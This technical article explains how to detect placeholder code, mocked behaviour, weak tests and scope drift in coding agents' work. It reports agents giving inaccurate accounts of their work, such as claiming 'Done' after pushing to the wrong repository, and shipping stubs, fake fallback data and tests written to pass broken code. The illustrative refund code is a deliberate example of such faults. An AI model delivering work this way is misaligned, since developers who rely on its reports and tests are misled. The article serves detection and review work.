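# Detecting placeholder code, weak tests and scope drift in the work of coding agents

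## How a change can pass its tests and still be unfinished

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files and runs commands by itself to complete a programming task. A developer describes the task in ordinary language, and the agent returns a change, which consists of the lines and files it added, edited or deleted. The change usually arrives as a pull request, a proposal to merge it into the project's shared code. Some changes pass all their tests although part of the work is missing, faked, barely tested or outside what the developer asked for, and a developer who relies on the test result will accept them.

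### What the agent delivers

GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes a typical arrangement. While the developer does something else, the agent creates a branch (a separate line of work in the project), edits the code there, writes a message for each edit and pushes the result. The delivery has three parts. The diff shows every changed line. The tests are small programs that call the new code, and each should contain an assertion, which compares what happened with what should have happened. The written report is the agent's account of the work, given in a closing message or in the pull request description.

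Many developers read an agent's report on its work first, and some read little else. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real sessions with the records of what the agents had done. Of these reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. They also studied 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong after a user objected. The largest group, 110 claims, overstated how complete the work was. In one of these cases, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository, and the pull request that the user wanted updated had received none of the work.

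Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) report a much lower figure in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*. They found a strong mismatch between description and code in 1.7% of 23,247 pull requests by agents. Their formula compares surface features, such as the length of the description and the types of file it mentions, with the diff. It missed almost half of the clear mismatches in a sample that the researchers had labelled by hand. It also has no access to the session, so it can miss false statements about what the agent ran or observed. The two percentages therefore measure different things, and 1.7% is not an upper limit on inaccurate descriptions. When the researchers sorted 432 full or partial mismatches by hand, the most common type (45.4%) was a description of changes that the agent had not made.

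### An invented example: adding refunds

In an invented example, a developer gives a coding agent this task: "Add refunds. Refunds over 500 need a manager. Write each refund to the ledger. Include tests." The agent delivers two functions and one test.

```python
# refunds.py
def is_approved(user, amount):
    return True

def refund(order_id, amount, user, ledger):
    if not is_approved(user, amount):
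        raise PermissionError
    return {"status": "refunded"}

# test_refunds.py
from unittest.mock import MagicMock
from refunds import refund

clerk = {"role": "clerk"}

def test_refund():
    result = refund("A1", 40, clerk, MagicMock())
    assert result is not None
```

The agent also reformats `invoices.py`, a file that has nothing to do with refunds.

The test calls `refund` with a clerk as the user, order A1 and an amount of 40. It passes a `MagicMock`, an object from Python's standard library that accepts any call, in place of a ledger. The `refund` function first calls `is_approved`, which returns `True` without checking the user or the amount. `refund` therefore does not raise `PermissionError` and returns a dictionary with the status "refunded". The test asserts that the result is not `None`, so it passes.

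Several things are wrong with this delivery:

- A clerk can approve a refund of any size. The line that raises `PermissionError` can never run.
- The function receives the ledger and never writes to it.
- No refund takes place. The code does not look up the order or return any money; it only produces a message that reports success.
- The test accepts any result other than `None`. It would pass if the status were "failed".
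- The only amount in the test is 40, so the rule about 500 plays no part in it.
- Nobody asked for changes to `invoices.py`.

### The four faults

Underimplementation means that the change lacks behaviour the task required, although it may look finished. Often a placeholder marks the gap. A placeholder is production code, such as an empty body or a fixed return value, that stands where the real implementation should be. `is_approved` is a placeholder. The missing ledger entry is underimplementation without a placeholder, because no line in `refund` stands in for the code that should write the entry.

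Researchers differ on what counts as incomplete code. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) counts a function as incomplete if its body is empty, if it raises a "not implemented" error or if a comment defers the work. A function that returns a constant, with no such wording near it, does not automatically count, since the author may have intended the constant. That definition therefore does not cover `is_approved`, which is a placeholder here because of the task's sentence about managers. The same code would be correct in a company where every employee may approve every refund.

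A mock is a stand-in for a real component, and mocked behaviour means that the mock only appears to do what the task required. Mocks have a proper use in tests, for example to test a payment system without moving real money. They become a problem when they remain in production code or replace the behaviour that the test should examine. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, found mocked behaviour in production code while building more than 15 applications with coding agents in 2025. In a journal application, the agent was supposed to connect a button to a service that summarises the day's entry. It used a placeholder access key instead of asking for a real one, so the call to the service failed and the user saw a fixed sentence beginning "Today was a good day" instead of a summary. Yang and colleagues describe a case in which a mock made a test misleading. An agent rebuilt a plugin,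 started it successfully against a mock client in 19 milliseconds and told the user that it should start normally, but the plugin hung on the user's next attempt.

The third fault is missing or weak tests. A weak test would still pass if the behaviour it is meant to check were wrong or missing. The refund test is weak, and approvals and the ledger have no tests.

Scope drift is a mismatch between the task and the change, in which the agent makes unrequested edits or leaves out requested parts. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* uses a workable standard for unrequested edits: they alter functions or files outside the target, and the requested work did not mechanically require them. The reformatting of `invoices.py` meets this standard. It may break nothing, but a reviewer now has to read those lines too and can more easily overlook the six that matter. Omissions overlap with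 underimplementation. The absent ledger entry is both, because the behaviour is missing from the code and a sentence of the task has no counterpart in the change.

### Why an agent's own tests are weak evidence

A test checks for what its author believes is correct behaviour. If a second person writes the tests from the task description, a misunderstanding in the code gets through only when both people share it or the tests don't cover it. If one agent writes both the code and the tests, it can build the same misreading into both, and the tests will pass despite the error.

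Running the tests and repairing the code does not remove this problem. *TDD-Agent* (2026) describes a system that generates tests along with the code and uses the test results to refine both. In most of its failed cases, the code passed the agent's generated tests but failed held-out tests, which check the required behaviour and are never shown to the agent. A defect that the agent's tests do not exercise produces no error message for the agent to act on.

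*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's own test results are a weak predictor of whether its code passes held-out tests. The study gave ten coding agents 73 features to build in successive stages, each extending the agent's earlier code, and ran held-out tests after every stage without telling the agent the outcome. In 73.8% of stages, the agent finished with its own tests passing. Of those stages, 52.7% passed the held-out tests of the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages. A fairer comparison, between agents facing the same stage of the same task, gives 52.9% when the agent's own tests passed and 47.9% when they failed.

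Errors carried over from earlier stages lower this average. Among stages whose self-written tests passed, about 71% also passed the held-out tests when the previous stage was sound, against 24.5% when it had failed. In 18.1% of the failed stages, the held-out tests would not compile, mostly because of mismatched names or types, which is a different problem from missing behaviour. The cases closest to the refund example mostly had other causes. In 239 stages that did not directly follow a failed stage, the agent's checks touched every acceptance criterion and passed, yet the held-out tests failed. Wrong logic or a misread specification accounted for 54.4% of these, and a missed case or partial implementation for another 24.3%.

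Agents also seem to be better at writing programs than at writing tests for them. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) gave agents detailed specifications of 165 applications. The programs that agents wrote from these specifications passed 82% of the reference tests, but the test suites they wrote from them caught fewer than 60% of the faults that the researchers had planted in copies of the programs. Most of the tests were valid, but they often lacked the combinations of inputs that would have exposed a fault.

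Coding agents tend to stop when their own tests pass. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) ran ten agents through chains of 20 consecutive requests on real projects and looked for the causes of failure. The agents left parts of the specification unimplemented and trusted their own tests, even though those tests barely lowered the chance of missing something. A language model assigned the causes, so the share of failures attributed to each is only a rough guide.

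### A signing ceremony that did not sign

In *The Agentic Harness Problem*, Mann describes a project of his own in which all this happened. He gave a team of coding agents a detailed specification for a terminal program that animates a threshold signature. In this kind of signature, two parties each hold part of a secret and must work together to sign a message. On the project's package page, *tss-ceremony* (2026), DisplaceTech promises that viewers can watch real cryptographic values as the program computes them and then verify the final signature independently.

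The agents built the opening scenes, in which the parties create their keys, and a polished set of bonus scenes, the lowest priority, that compare the method with another one. Scenes 5 to 11, which cover the signing itself and which Mann had ranked highest, remained placeholders. Scenes 12 and 13 were complete, but users couldn't reach them because the main program treated scenes 5 to 14 as one block of placeholders.

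The exercise was meant to ensure that one party could not sign alone, but `SignMessage()` produced a signature using only one party's private key. The signature matched that party's public key instead of the combined key. A comment in the code described this as "simplified signing for demonstration".

The tests passed because, Mann explains, the agents had written them "against the broken behavior". The tests also checked components in isolation, so they did not reveal the gap between the working cryptographic parts and the screen. The suite did include round-trip checks and compatibility checks against OpenSSL, a standard cryptographic tool, and he judges the individual cryptographic steps correct.

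That account comes from one developer on one project and gives no test counts. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, 2026) gives some. For the study, Claude Code rebuilt ten Linux programs from their manuals, with human supervision and repeated audits by separate agents. Its version of `less`, a program for viewing text, read and stored eleven command-line options that had no effect. Four audits missed the fault. So did the test suite, in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed, because some tests checked only that the program accepted an option. The agents' version of `make`, which builds software from source code, passed every test they had written but could at first build little more than a simple C program. Attempts to build the Linux kernel and 17 other packages exposed the missing features, which the agents took about another week to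 add. After that work, the ten programs were typically as reliable under random inputs as the human-written originals, and often more so.

### Reading, running and judging

Some checks for these faults only read the code. A static rule is a fixed check that searches a file or a diff for a pattern without running anything. Static rules take little compute and work even on a program that does not start. But they examine only the text, and `return True` is the same text in a placeholder and in a correct function.

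Other checks run the code and observe what it does. These include the agent's own tests, held-out tests, and trials on copies of the program with deliberate faults. Running the code exposes behaviour that is hard to see by reading it, but these checks cover only the inputs someone chose and compare the output only with the results someone wrote down as correct.

A check can also compare the change with the task to determine whether it does what the developer requested and no more. People do this when they review code, and project maintainers sometimes reject patches that pass every test. A language model used this way is called a model judge. This is the only kind of check that uses the sentence "Write each refund to the ledger" without someone first turning it into a rule or a test. It can also be wrong. When Cuadron and Gupta asked ten models to judge a set of finished implementations,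 half of which were correct, the models answered correctly 53% of the time.

Precision and recall measure how well a check performs. Precision is the share of its alarms that are right, and recall is the share of real faults that raise an alarm.

A check that flags every change has perfect recall but is useless, because its precision is only the share of changes that are faulty. Yang and colleagues measured precision and recall for a model that looked for unfaithful claims in work reports. When simply asked to find these claims, the model caught about 60% of them, and about 79% of its alarms were right. When given a list of patterns the researchers had found in earlier reports, it reached 91% precision and 87% recall.

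## Rules that find code left unimplemented

Static rules for placeholders check one function at a time. They flag a function when its body seems too small for the job its name and parameters imply. The rules are short, but it is hard to tell an unfinished function from one that is small on purpose.

### The procedure

A parser turns each changed file into a syntax tree, in which a function contains its statements and each statement contains its expressions. Working on the tree instead of the text avoids some simple mistakes. The words `return True` inside a comment or a quoted string do not look like a return statement, and line breaks make no difference. In outline, the procedure is:

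```text
for each changed production file:
    tree = parse(file)
    for each function in tree whose lines overlap the diff:
        if exempt(function): continue
        body = statements without comments and docstrings

        if body is empty:
            flag "empty body"
        if body only raises a not-implemented error:
            flag "not implemented"
        if body only returns a constant, and function has parameters:
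            flag "constant return"
        if body catches an error and then does nothing:
            flag "ignored error"
        if name implies an effect (save, send, delete)
           and no call in body could produce it:
            flag "missing effect"
        for each parameter that body never reads:
            warn "unused parameter"

reachable = every function that calls from an entry point lead to
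for each new or edited function not in reachable:
    flag "unconnected"
```

The diff gives the line numbers the agent changed, and the syntax tree gives the first and last line of every function. The functions to check are those whose lines overlap the changed ones. They include edited functions as well as new ones, because an agent can replace a working body with a placeholder. Deleted functions have no body to inspect, and finding them requires comparing the file with its old version.

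A docstring is the description at the top of a Python function. Python's parser keeps it as a statement, so the rule removes it. Otherwise, a function containing only a docstring would appear to have a body. Python also requires every function to contain at least one statement, so programmers fill an empty one with `pass` or three dots (`...`). Both do nothing, and the rule treats them as empty.

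Not-implemented errors differ between languages. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* lists `raise NotImplementedError` from Python, `UnsupportedOperationException` from Java, and `todo!()` and `unimplemented!()` from Rust. It also includes any error whose message contains phrases such as "not implemented", "placeholder" or "finish later". Flagging these errors is usually right, because code that stops with one cannot have done its work. But Java's read-only lists, for example, throw `UnsupportedOperationException` on purpose when a program tries to add to them.

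An ignored error is weaker evidence of unimplemented code, because ignoring an error is sometimes correct. A program that deletes a temporary file can safely ignore an error saying the file is already gone. But if a payment fails and the code catches the error and does nothing, the program continues as though the customer had paid.

The rule for missing effects needs two lists, one of verbs that imply an effect and one of calls that can produce it. For `save_user`, the second list would include a database insert, a file write and a request to another service. The rule also has to follow calls into the project's own code, since `save_user` may call a helper that writes the data. Eventually it will reach a call to an outside library that is on neither list. Flagging the function in that case lowers precision, while passing it lowers recall.

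### The refund example

In the refund example, the procedure visits `is_approved` and `refund`. The function `is_approved` takes a user and an amount, but its body is just `return True`. This triggers the constant-return rule and a warning for each of the two unused parameters.

`refund` passes almost every rule. Its body contains a condition, a call, an error and a return value, so it is neither empty nor a bare constant, and "refund" is not among the verbs in the outline. Of the rules about function bodies, only the one for unused parameters flags it, because the function never reads `ledger` or `order_id`. The warning about `ledger` points to the missing ledger entry, and the one about `order_id` suggests that the function never looks up the order. No warning identifies the missing money transfer. Adding "refund" to the verbs would produce a stronger warning, since the body calls only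 `is_approved`, but someone has to think of the verb beforehand.

Both warnings would have disappeared if the agent had added one line logging the order number and the ledger's name. Both parameters would then count as read, and `refund` would pass while still refunding nothing. A search for unread parameters could also have missed the dead options in the rebuilt version of `less`, because that program did read them.

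### How often such a rule is right

In *Décalage*, Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues (2026) compared a rule of this kind with human judgement. They had four small language models write C++ functions from public requirements documents. The rule classified a function as a stub, their word for a placeholder, if its body was empty, if it did nothing except print, return a constant or declare a variable, or if it contained wording such as "in a real implementation". Two annotators labelled 100 of the functions without seeing the rule's results. The rule had a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.91 against one annotator's labels, and 0.82 and 0.86 against the other's.

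The rule found most of the functions that each annotator called stubs, and between 18% and 35% of its alarms were wrong. Part of that spread comes from disagreement between the annotators. One marked 43 of the 100 functions as stubs and the other marked 57, so no rule could have matched both.

The recall figures are probably too high. The researchers drew 20 functions from each of five classes, three of which were kinds of stub, so the rule had flagged 60 of the 100 functions. In the models' whole output, it flagged about 28%. A sample with that proportion would have included more unflagged functions, and therefore more missed stubs.

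The 28% figure is weak evidence about coding agents, because these models had between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind commercial agents. Their mistakes can still resemble those of coding agents. When asked to validate the HTML of a website, one model explained how it would parse the page and scan it for harmful content, named libraries for the job, and then wrote a function body consisting of comments and `return true`.

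Mahmud and colleagues also compared each function's explanation with its code, excluding functions with no statements. When the prompt asked for secure code, a pattern search found no check in 50.1% of the functions whose explanation mentioned one. The search was coarse and they did not verify its results by hand, but the idea extends the missing-effect rule, because an agent's stated plan can imply behaviour just as a function's name can.

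### Exemptions and their cost

Some correct code looks exactly like a placeholder. A rule that flags all of it will annoy developers until they switch it off, but every exemption can let real placeholders go undetected.

| Exemption | Why the code can be sound | What escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract methods | A base class names the method and leaves the body to its subclasses | A method that no subclass ever implements |
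| Interface declarations | They only list the functions that other code must provide | An interface with no working code behind it |
| Intended no-ops | Doing nothing is correct, as in a logger that discards its messages | Any placeholder with the name or comment that the exemption accepts |
| Constant returns | Some answers never vary, such as the name of a file format | `is_approved` |
| Unused parameters that a framework requires | The framework passes the same arguments to every function | A function that ignores data it should process |

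For abstract methods and interfaces, a rule can recover most of the loss by exempting an empty abstract method only if an ordinary class in the project implements it. Classes in the test folder should not count, because a mock there could implement the method without doing anything useful.

Intended no-ops are harder to handle because nothing else in the code shows that they are intentional. A team can require a comment such as "intentionally empty", but an agent can write that comment too. A list of approved no-ops that only people may edit is safer but takes more upkeep.

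Definitions differ on whether a function that only returns a constant is a stub. The one in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* exempts unmarked constant returns, including `is_approved`. Mahmud and colleagues counted every bare constant return as a stub, which may account for some of their false alarms. The outline above flags a constant return only when the function has parameters, so it catches `is_approved` but not `max_retries()`, which takes no input and returns 3.

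### Comments that admit the gap

Programmers often mark unfinished work with a word such as TODO, FIXME, HACK or XXX in a comment. A text search finds these words in any language without a parser.

In *TODO*, Al Mujahid and Imran (2026) used such a search to study technical debt, meaning shortcomings that developers leave in the code to deal with later. They searched public Python and JavaScript projects for comments that mention AI tools and collected 6,540 distinct ones, covering November 2022 to July 2025. Ninety-six contained one of the four words. Two annotators read all 96 and discarded 15, ten because the developer had mentioned AI without using it and five because they described no debt. This suggests that the words are a reliable sign of debt where they appear.

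Of the 81 comments that remained, 33 concerned code design, 17 concerned requirements (in this study, incomplete code) and 17 concerned missing or inadequate tests. The rest concerned defects (11) and documentation (3). Developers, not coding agents, wrote these comments about AI-generated code. A typical one reads "TODO: test this Copilot generated code". Tests accounted for 21% of the comments, against about 2% in Maldonado and colleagues' earlier study of debt comments. Al Mujahid and Imran treat the comparison as exploratory because they had so few comments.

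The study began with comments, so it doesn't estimate how much unfinished code had none. The main weakness of text markers as a check on agents is that a search finds only the gaps that the author knew about and chose to write down. The refund example contains no marker. Authors also describe gaps in words that the search doesn't cover. In Mann's program, the comment on the faulty signing function contained the word "simplified", which none of the four search words would match. Adding "simplified" and "for now" to the list would catch more of these gaps, but it would also flag many comments on finished code.

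*A-JIT* (2026) describes a stricter marker. In the programming language Bosque, a developer or agent can write `?_` in place of a missing body and attach the expected types, conditions and examples of input and output. A tool can then list every marked gap without interpreting comments, but the developer or agent still has to know that the code is unfinished and mark it.

### Placeholders that survive the tests

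*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* mainly examined whether agents find it harder to build on code written by agents than on code written by people. It also had the material to show how often agents leave placeholders in code that passes its tests.

The researchers took 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks based on real software projects. For each task they emptied the relevant functions, keeping only the names and parameters, and asked an agent to rewrite them from a description. They kept the agent's version only if it passed all the tests of existing behaviour and did not already solve the benchmark's original problem. The agent then attempted that problem twice, once starting from its own version and once from the human original. The researchers tested Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5. The models usually did worse when they started from agent code, with success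 rates up to 13.1 percentage points lower, though a few combinations of model and benchmark showed no loss or a gain.

To look for causes, a model judge compared 2,517 agent versions with the human originals and put each into one of ten categories. One category, INCOMPLETE, covered versions that left at least one of the emptied functions unfinished. The judge classed 364 versions as equivalent to the original or different only in style. The paper does not break down the other 2,153, so it gives no count for INCOMPLETE.

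Even a low count would not have shown that agents rarely leave placeholders. An empty function tends to fail the existing tests, so the researchers' filter will have removed most placeholders before the code reached the judge. The cases left under INCOMPLETE would be placeholders that the tests had missed, which are the ones static rules are most needed to find.

The study does report a result that bears on ignored errors. Among tasks where only one of the two attempts succeeded, the odds that the successful attempt was the one on human code were 1.83 times as high when the agent's version changed how input was validated or errors were handled. In one example, the human version of a function returns zero when an operation fails, so that the calling code can detect the failure. The agent's version searches the error message for certain keywords and, if it finds them, prints the message and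 continues, which caused a later test to fail. A rule that looks for errors followed by no action would miss this, because the code prints a message. Extending the rule to code that only prints the error would catch it, but would also raise more false alarms.

That example is atypical. A judge examined 262 tasks on which only the attempt from human code succeeded and the agent's version differed in more than style. It traced the failure to that difference in 54 of them (20.6%).

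### Finished code that nothing calls

A function can pass every rule about its body and still do nothing for the user if the program never runs it. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* reports an example from DryRun Security, a vendor with its own AI code review tool. DryRun had three agents, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, each build two applications: a web app for tracking children's allergies and a browser racing game. Every codebase contained a component for rate limiting, which stops a client from sending too many requests in a short time, but no agent had connected it to the application. A search of the code would have found the component even though the server would have accepted unlimited requests.

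DryRun scanned the code with its own product, and the company benefits if ordinary scanners look inadequate. Its total of 143 security issues in 30 pull requests therefore needs independent confirmation. The finding about rate limiting is narrower, and anyone with the code could check it.

Scanners that search for dangerous calls and text patterns miss unused components because they don't trace whether a component is in use. A reachability analysis can find them. It starts from the program's entry points, such as its main function, the functions that answer web requests and the commands a user can type. It marks every function these call, then every function those call, and so on until it finds no more. Any function still unmarked is unconnected. Tests must not count as entry points, because a test of an otherwise unused rate limiter would make the limiter look connected.

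The analysis also has to account for connections that do not look like calls. For example, a web framework runs a rate limiter that the program has registered, often in a line such as `app.use(limiter)`, so the project's own code never calls it directly. Some frameworks find functions through a configuration file or build a function's name while the program runs. An analysis that misses such links reports working code as unconnected. No analysis can determine in every case which code will run, so each tool has to allow either more false alarms or more missed faults.

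This check would miss another of DryRun's findings. In all three versions of the game, the agents had written a login check and connected it to ordinary web requests but not to the WebSocket, a connection that stays open so that browser and server can exchange messages. Because the login check can be reached through the ordinary requests, the analysis marks it as connected. Catching the fault requires a more specific rule that every entry point must pass through the login check, and the team has to decide on that rule for its own application.

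In the refund example, only the test calls `refund`. This is fine if other programs import `refunds.py` as a library, because a library's public functions are its entry points. But if the file belongs to a web shop, the analysis would report that no part of the shop can issue a refund. The same analysis should have found the two unreachable scenes in Mann's program.

### A scanner and a model that look for gaps

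AINAScan is a scanner with rules much like those in the outline. Its developer, 문세환, in *The 15 bugs AI coding assistants generate over and over*, explains that it works on syntax trees and uses no language model, so the same code always gives the same result. It has 33 security rules and 15 for structural mistakes that AI coding assistants make. These are the ones closest to unfinished code:

| Rule | What triggers it |
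|---|---|
| MISSING_WRITE | A save or store function with no database write |
| STUB_SKELETON | A function that just returns `{}` or `None` |
| INPUT_OUTPUT_DISCONNECTED | Parameters that the body never uses |
| EMPTY_EXCEPT | An error that the code catches and ignores |
| DEAD_CALL_RESULT | Calls to three services whose results the code ignores |
| HARDCODED_TABLE | A 40-key dictionary in place of a database query, a form of fake data in production code |
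| TODO_PLACEHOLDER | TODO or FIXME left in production code |

In the published example for MISSING_WRITE, a function called `save_user` validates its data and returns a dictionary with the status "saved" without writing anything. `refund` is similar, but going by the descriptions, the rule would not apply to it because its name contains neither "save" nor "store". STUB_SKELETON would not apply to `is_approved`, which returns `True` rather than `{}` or `None`. INPUT_OUTPUT_DISCONNECTED fits `is_approved`, and it also fits `refund` if one unused parameter is enough.

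문세환 reports that changing the security rules to look for a safety check shortly before a risky line cut false positives on well-maintained projects such as Django from about 40% to almost none. The post gives no separate figure for the structural rules. It also mentions a test on ten very popular projects that produced no false positives on legitimate code, but a scanner that never raised an alarm would get the same result, and nobody has published this scanner's recall.

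A language model can look for gaps without such a list. *Finding Plotholes in AI-Assisted Code* describes Plothole, a tool that sends each file to Devstral, a coding model from Mistral that runs on a single graphics card at home. On a project of 98 files, Plothole reported 11 findings in eight files, four of them in test files. The more useful findings included two logging functions that should have returned a logger with extra information attached but returned the same logger unchanged. Such errors are hard to catch with a fixed rule because returning the same object is often correct.

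The only finding that Plothole rated as high severity on that project was probably a false alarm. It classed the comment "Get dashboard data" as a TODO, but Claude Code, which had written the code, replied that the comment described a finished function. On another project, of 30 files, Plothole reported only that the program accepted any non-empty API key. In fact, the program looked up the key in its store, but a comment above that code described a debugging check for an empty key.

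In both cases, a comment seems to have caused the model's error. A rule that discards comments before examining the body cannot make this error, but it also cannot use the comments that showed the two logging functions were placeholders.

The developer also planted a fake function with a "fix later" comment, and a dead-code detector did not report it. Claude Code explained that even staticcheck, a standard checker for the Go language, does not flag exported functions, because other parts of a program may call them. It said Plothole would be more likely to catch the function. The developer does not describe a run that confirms this and has not yet built a set of test cases to measure how often Plothole is right.

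## Rules that find mocks standing in for real behaviour

A search for words such as `mock` and `fake` finds most of the mocks in a project, but it can't identify the harmful ones, because the same object can make one test reliable and another worthless. A rule for finding harmful mocks has to be based on what the mock replaces and what the test checks afterwards.

### Five kinds of test double

Testers call any stand-in for a real component a test double. In *Test Double Patterns*, Meszaros (2007) distinguishes five kinds and uses "mock" for only one.

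| Kind | What it does | One line of Python |
|---|---|---|
| Dummy | Fills a parameter that the code never uses | `ledger = object()` |
| Stub | Returns an answer that the test has chosen | `bank.authorize.return_value = True` |
| Spy | Records calls so that the test can check them later | `ledger = Mock(wraps=real_ledger)` |
| Mock (narrow sense) | Compares the calls with those the test expects | `ledger.write.assert_called_once_with("A1", 40)` |
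| Fake | Does the real job in a simpler way | `db = sqlite3.connect(":memory:")` |

The spy in the table also passes each call to the real ledger, although a spy does not have to. The fake is a small in-memory database that disappears when the test ends.

These categories overlap in practice. A `Mock` object from Python's standard library can serve as a dummy, a stub, a spy or a mock, depending on how the test uses it, so you can't tell which it is from the name. A fake can also look like a fault. The Clean Code Blog (2014) gives the example of a login checker that accepts anyone called Bob, which is convenient in a test but would be a security hole in production.

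### When a mock is the right choice

Meszaros recommends a test double when the real component is slow, unavailable or unable to produce the result a test needs, or when running it would have unwanted side effects. In one of his examples, a function that displays the time should show "Midnight" at 12 a.m. With the real clock, its test would pass only around midnight, so a stub supplies the time instead. In another case, replacing a database with in-memory tables made the tests run 50 times faster. Mocks also make sense for paid services, since a developer may run the same tests many times a day.

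A mock can also expose a fault that doesn't change the return value. *Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a payment function that may contact the bank up to three times but should retry only after a timeout. In the test, the mocked bank times out on the first call and approves the payment on the second. A faulty version calls the bank a third time instead of stopping, but it returns `true` just as a correct version does, so an assertion about the result passes for both. Only an assertion that the bank received exactly two calls catches the fault.

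### Mocks and invented data in production code

Production code rarely has a good reason to import a test library such as `unittest.mock` for Python or Mockito for Java, so a rule can flag every such import outside the test files. Most exceptions are packages made to help with testing. *Mock autospec*, a guide from the open-source cloud computing project OpenStack, describes one that changes how Python's mocks behave. The rule also has to recognise test files correctly, because exempting every path that contains "test" would also exempt a production folder called `latest`.

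An agent can leave a mock in production without importing anything. It may write its own `FakeLedger` class, which a search for telltale names would find, along with harmless code from a website that offers mock exams. It may also return invented data when a call to a service fails, with no telltale name at all. Code like this would produce the stock summary that users saw in DAPLab's journal application:

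```python
def summarise(entry):
    try:
        return client.summarise(entry)
    except ServiceError:
        return "Today was a good day..."
```

The earlier rules for placeholders miss this function because it makes a real call rather than just returning a constant, and it acts on the error rather than ignoring it. A more specific rule flags code that calls an outside service and returns fixed data if the call fails. A search for placeholder access keys such as `"your-key-here"` could also have revealed why the call failed in that application.

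Some fallbacks are legitimate, such as a shop showing a standard list of bestsellers when its recommendation service is down. The fallback in the journal application is a problem because the user could mistake the invented sentence for a real summary. A rule can approximate this distinction by exempting empty values, saved earlier results and results that carry an error message. But an empty value can mislead too, for example if a banking app shows a balance of zero because it could not reach the bank.

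DAPLab also describes a version of the fault with no invented data. The journal application catches the error and logs it in the developer console, but the user keeps seeing "Generating…". A rule to find this would have to check whether the error-handling code changes what the user sees. DAPLab tested five tools up to November 2025 and reports which kinds of failure it saw in each, but not how often they occurred.

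### How often agents add mocks to tests

Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, examined over 1.2 million commits, or saved sets of edits, from 2025. The commits came from 2,168 GitHub repositories written mainly in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. Every repository contained configuration files for Claude, Copilot or Cursor. The researchers identified the relevant commits as follows:

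- An agent commit names a coding agent as its author or co-author. They checked 500 of these by hand, and all were correct.
- A test commit adds or edits a test file, which they recognised by a name such as `test_foo.py` or `foo.spec.ts`, or by a folder path containing "test".
- A mock commit is a test commit that introduces a new identifier (a name in the code) containing "dummy", "stub", "spy", "mock", "fake" or "monkeypatch". Python's `patch` counts only where the code uses it in the standard ways to install a mock.

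Agents added mocks in 3,934 of their 11,035 test commits (36%), compared with 40,966 of the other 158,326 test commits (26%). The 36% is a share of the agents' test commits, not of all their commits, as the paper's abstract describes it. Agents also worked on tests more often, in 23% of their commits compared with 13% of other commits.

The gap is smaller within individual repositories. In the 179 repositories with at least 50 agent commits, the median share of test commits that added mocks was 36% for agents and 28% for others, which the researchers class as a small effect. In the 282 repositories with 10 to 49 agent commits, the medians were 27% and 24%, a negligible effect.

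Hora and Robbes also compared the kinds of mock used in the 496 repositories where agents had added any. The "mock" type appeared in agent commits in 95% of these repositories and in other commits in 91%. Fakes appeared in agent commits in 32% and in other commits in 57%, while spies appeared in 33% and 51%. They suggest that agents use less varied test doubles. But a repository counted if it had even one commit with that kind of mock, and non-agents made about ten times as many mock commits across the whole dataset, which gave them more chances to use each kind. Mocks were also classified by name, so a `MagicMock` counts as a "mock" even when it serves as a stub.

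None of these figures measures excessive mocking. The researchers checked by hand 100 commits that their method had flagged as containing mocks, and 94 did, a precision of 94%. They did not judge whether the mocks were necessary. The comparison also does not control for the kind of task. If developers give agents more work on code that calls outside services, agents will add more mocks even if they use them as carefully as people do. Some agent commits probably went unrecognised, because a developer can commit an agent's work without naming the agent.

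Some projects tell agents when to use mocks. The instructions for Claude in the browser-use project include "Never mock anything in tests, always use real objects!!", with an exception for language models. Hora and Robbes found five agent commits there that added mocks, two of which did not seem to fall under the exception.

### Replacing the function under test

A test proves nothing about a function if it replaces that function with a mock. Suppose an agent writes this test for the refund example:

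```python
import refunds
from unittest.mock import patch

def test_clerk_cannot_approve_900():
    with patch("refunds.is_approved", return_value=False):
        assert refunds.is_approved(clerk, 900) is False
```

Inside the `with` block, `patch` replaces `is_approved` with a mock that returns `False`. The test passes, although the real function approves everyone. Meszaros writes that people new to stubs often make the mistake of replacing part of the code they are testing.

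A rule can find tests that mock the function they are meant to check by comparing the functions each test replaces with those it calls directly. The rule should compare individual functions, not whole files, because a test can properly mock one function in a file while checking another. For example, a test of `refund` can replace `is_approved` with a mock that refuses approval, to check that `refund` then raises `PermissionError`.

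The rule would still flag some sound tests. For example, a test may count how often a recursive function calls itself by replacing it with a spy that passes every call to the real function. Exempting mocks that use `wraps` and have no return value set avoids this false alarm. According to Python's *unittest.mock* documentation, a mock with its own return value no longer passes calls on.

### Checking the answer the test gave the mock

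Another kind of empty test tells a mock what to return and then asserts that it returned it:

```python
gateway = Mock()
gateway.pay.return_value = "paid"
assert gateway.pay(40) == "paid"
```

A test that calls a mock directly and checks that it returns its assigned value runs no production code. A rule can collect the values that a test assigns to its mocks and flag any assertion that expects one of them.

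Ning and colleagues' payment test would trigger this rule, because the mocked bank returns `true` and the test asserts that the result is `true`. The assertion is still useful, because that result depends on the production code retrying after the timeout. Limiting the rule to tests that call no production code would avoid this false alarm, but the rule would then miss tests of a production function that returns the mock's value without doing the other work it should.

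### Accepting calls that the real object would reject

A `MagicMock` creates any method that the code asks for. Suppose the project's `Ledger` class has a `write` method but no `post_refund`:

```python
ledger = MagicMock()
ledger.post_refund("A1", 40)    # works

ledger = create_autospec(Ledger, instance=True)
ledger.post_refund("A1", 40)    # AttributeError
```

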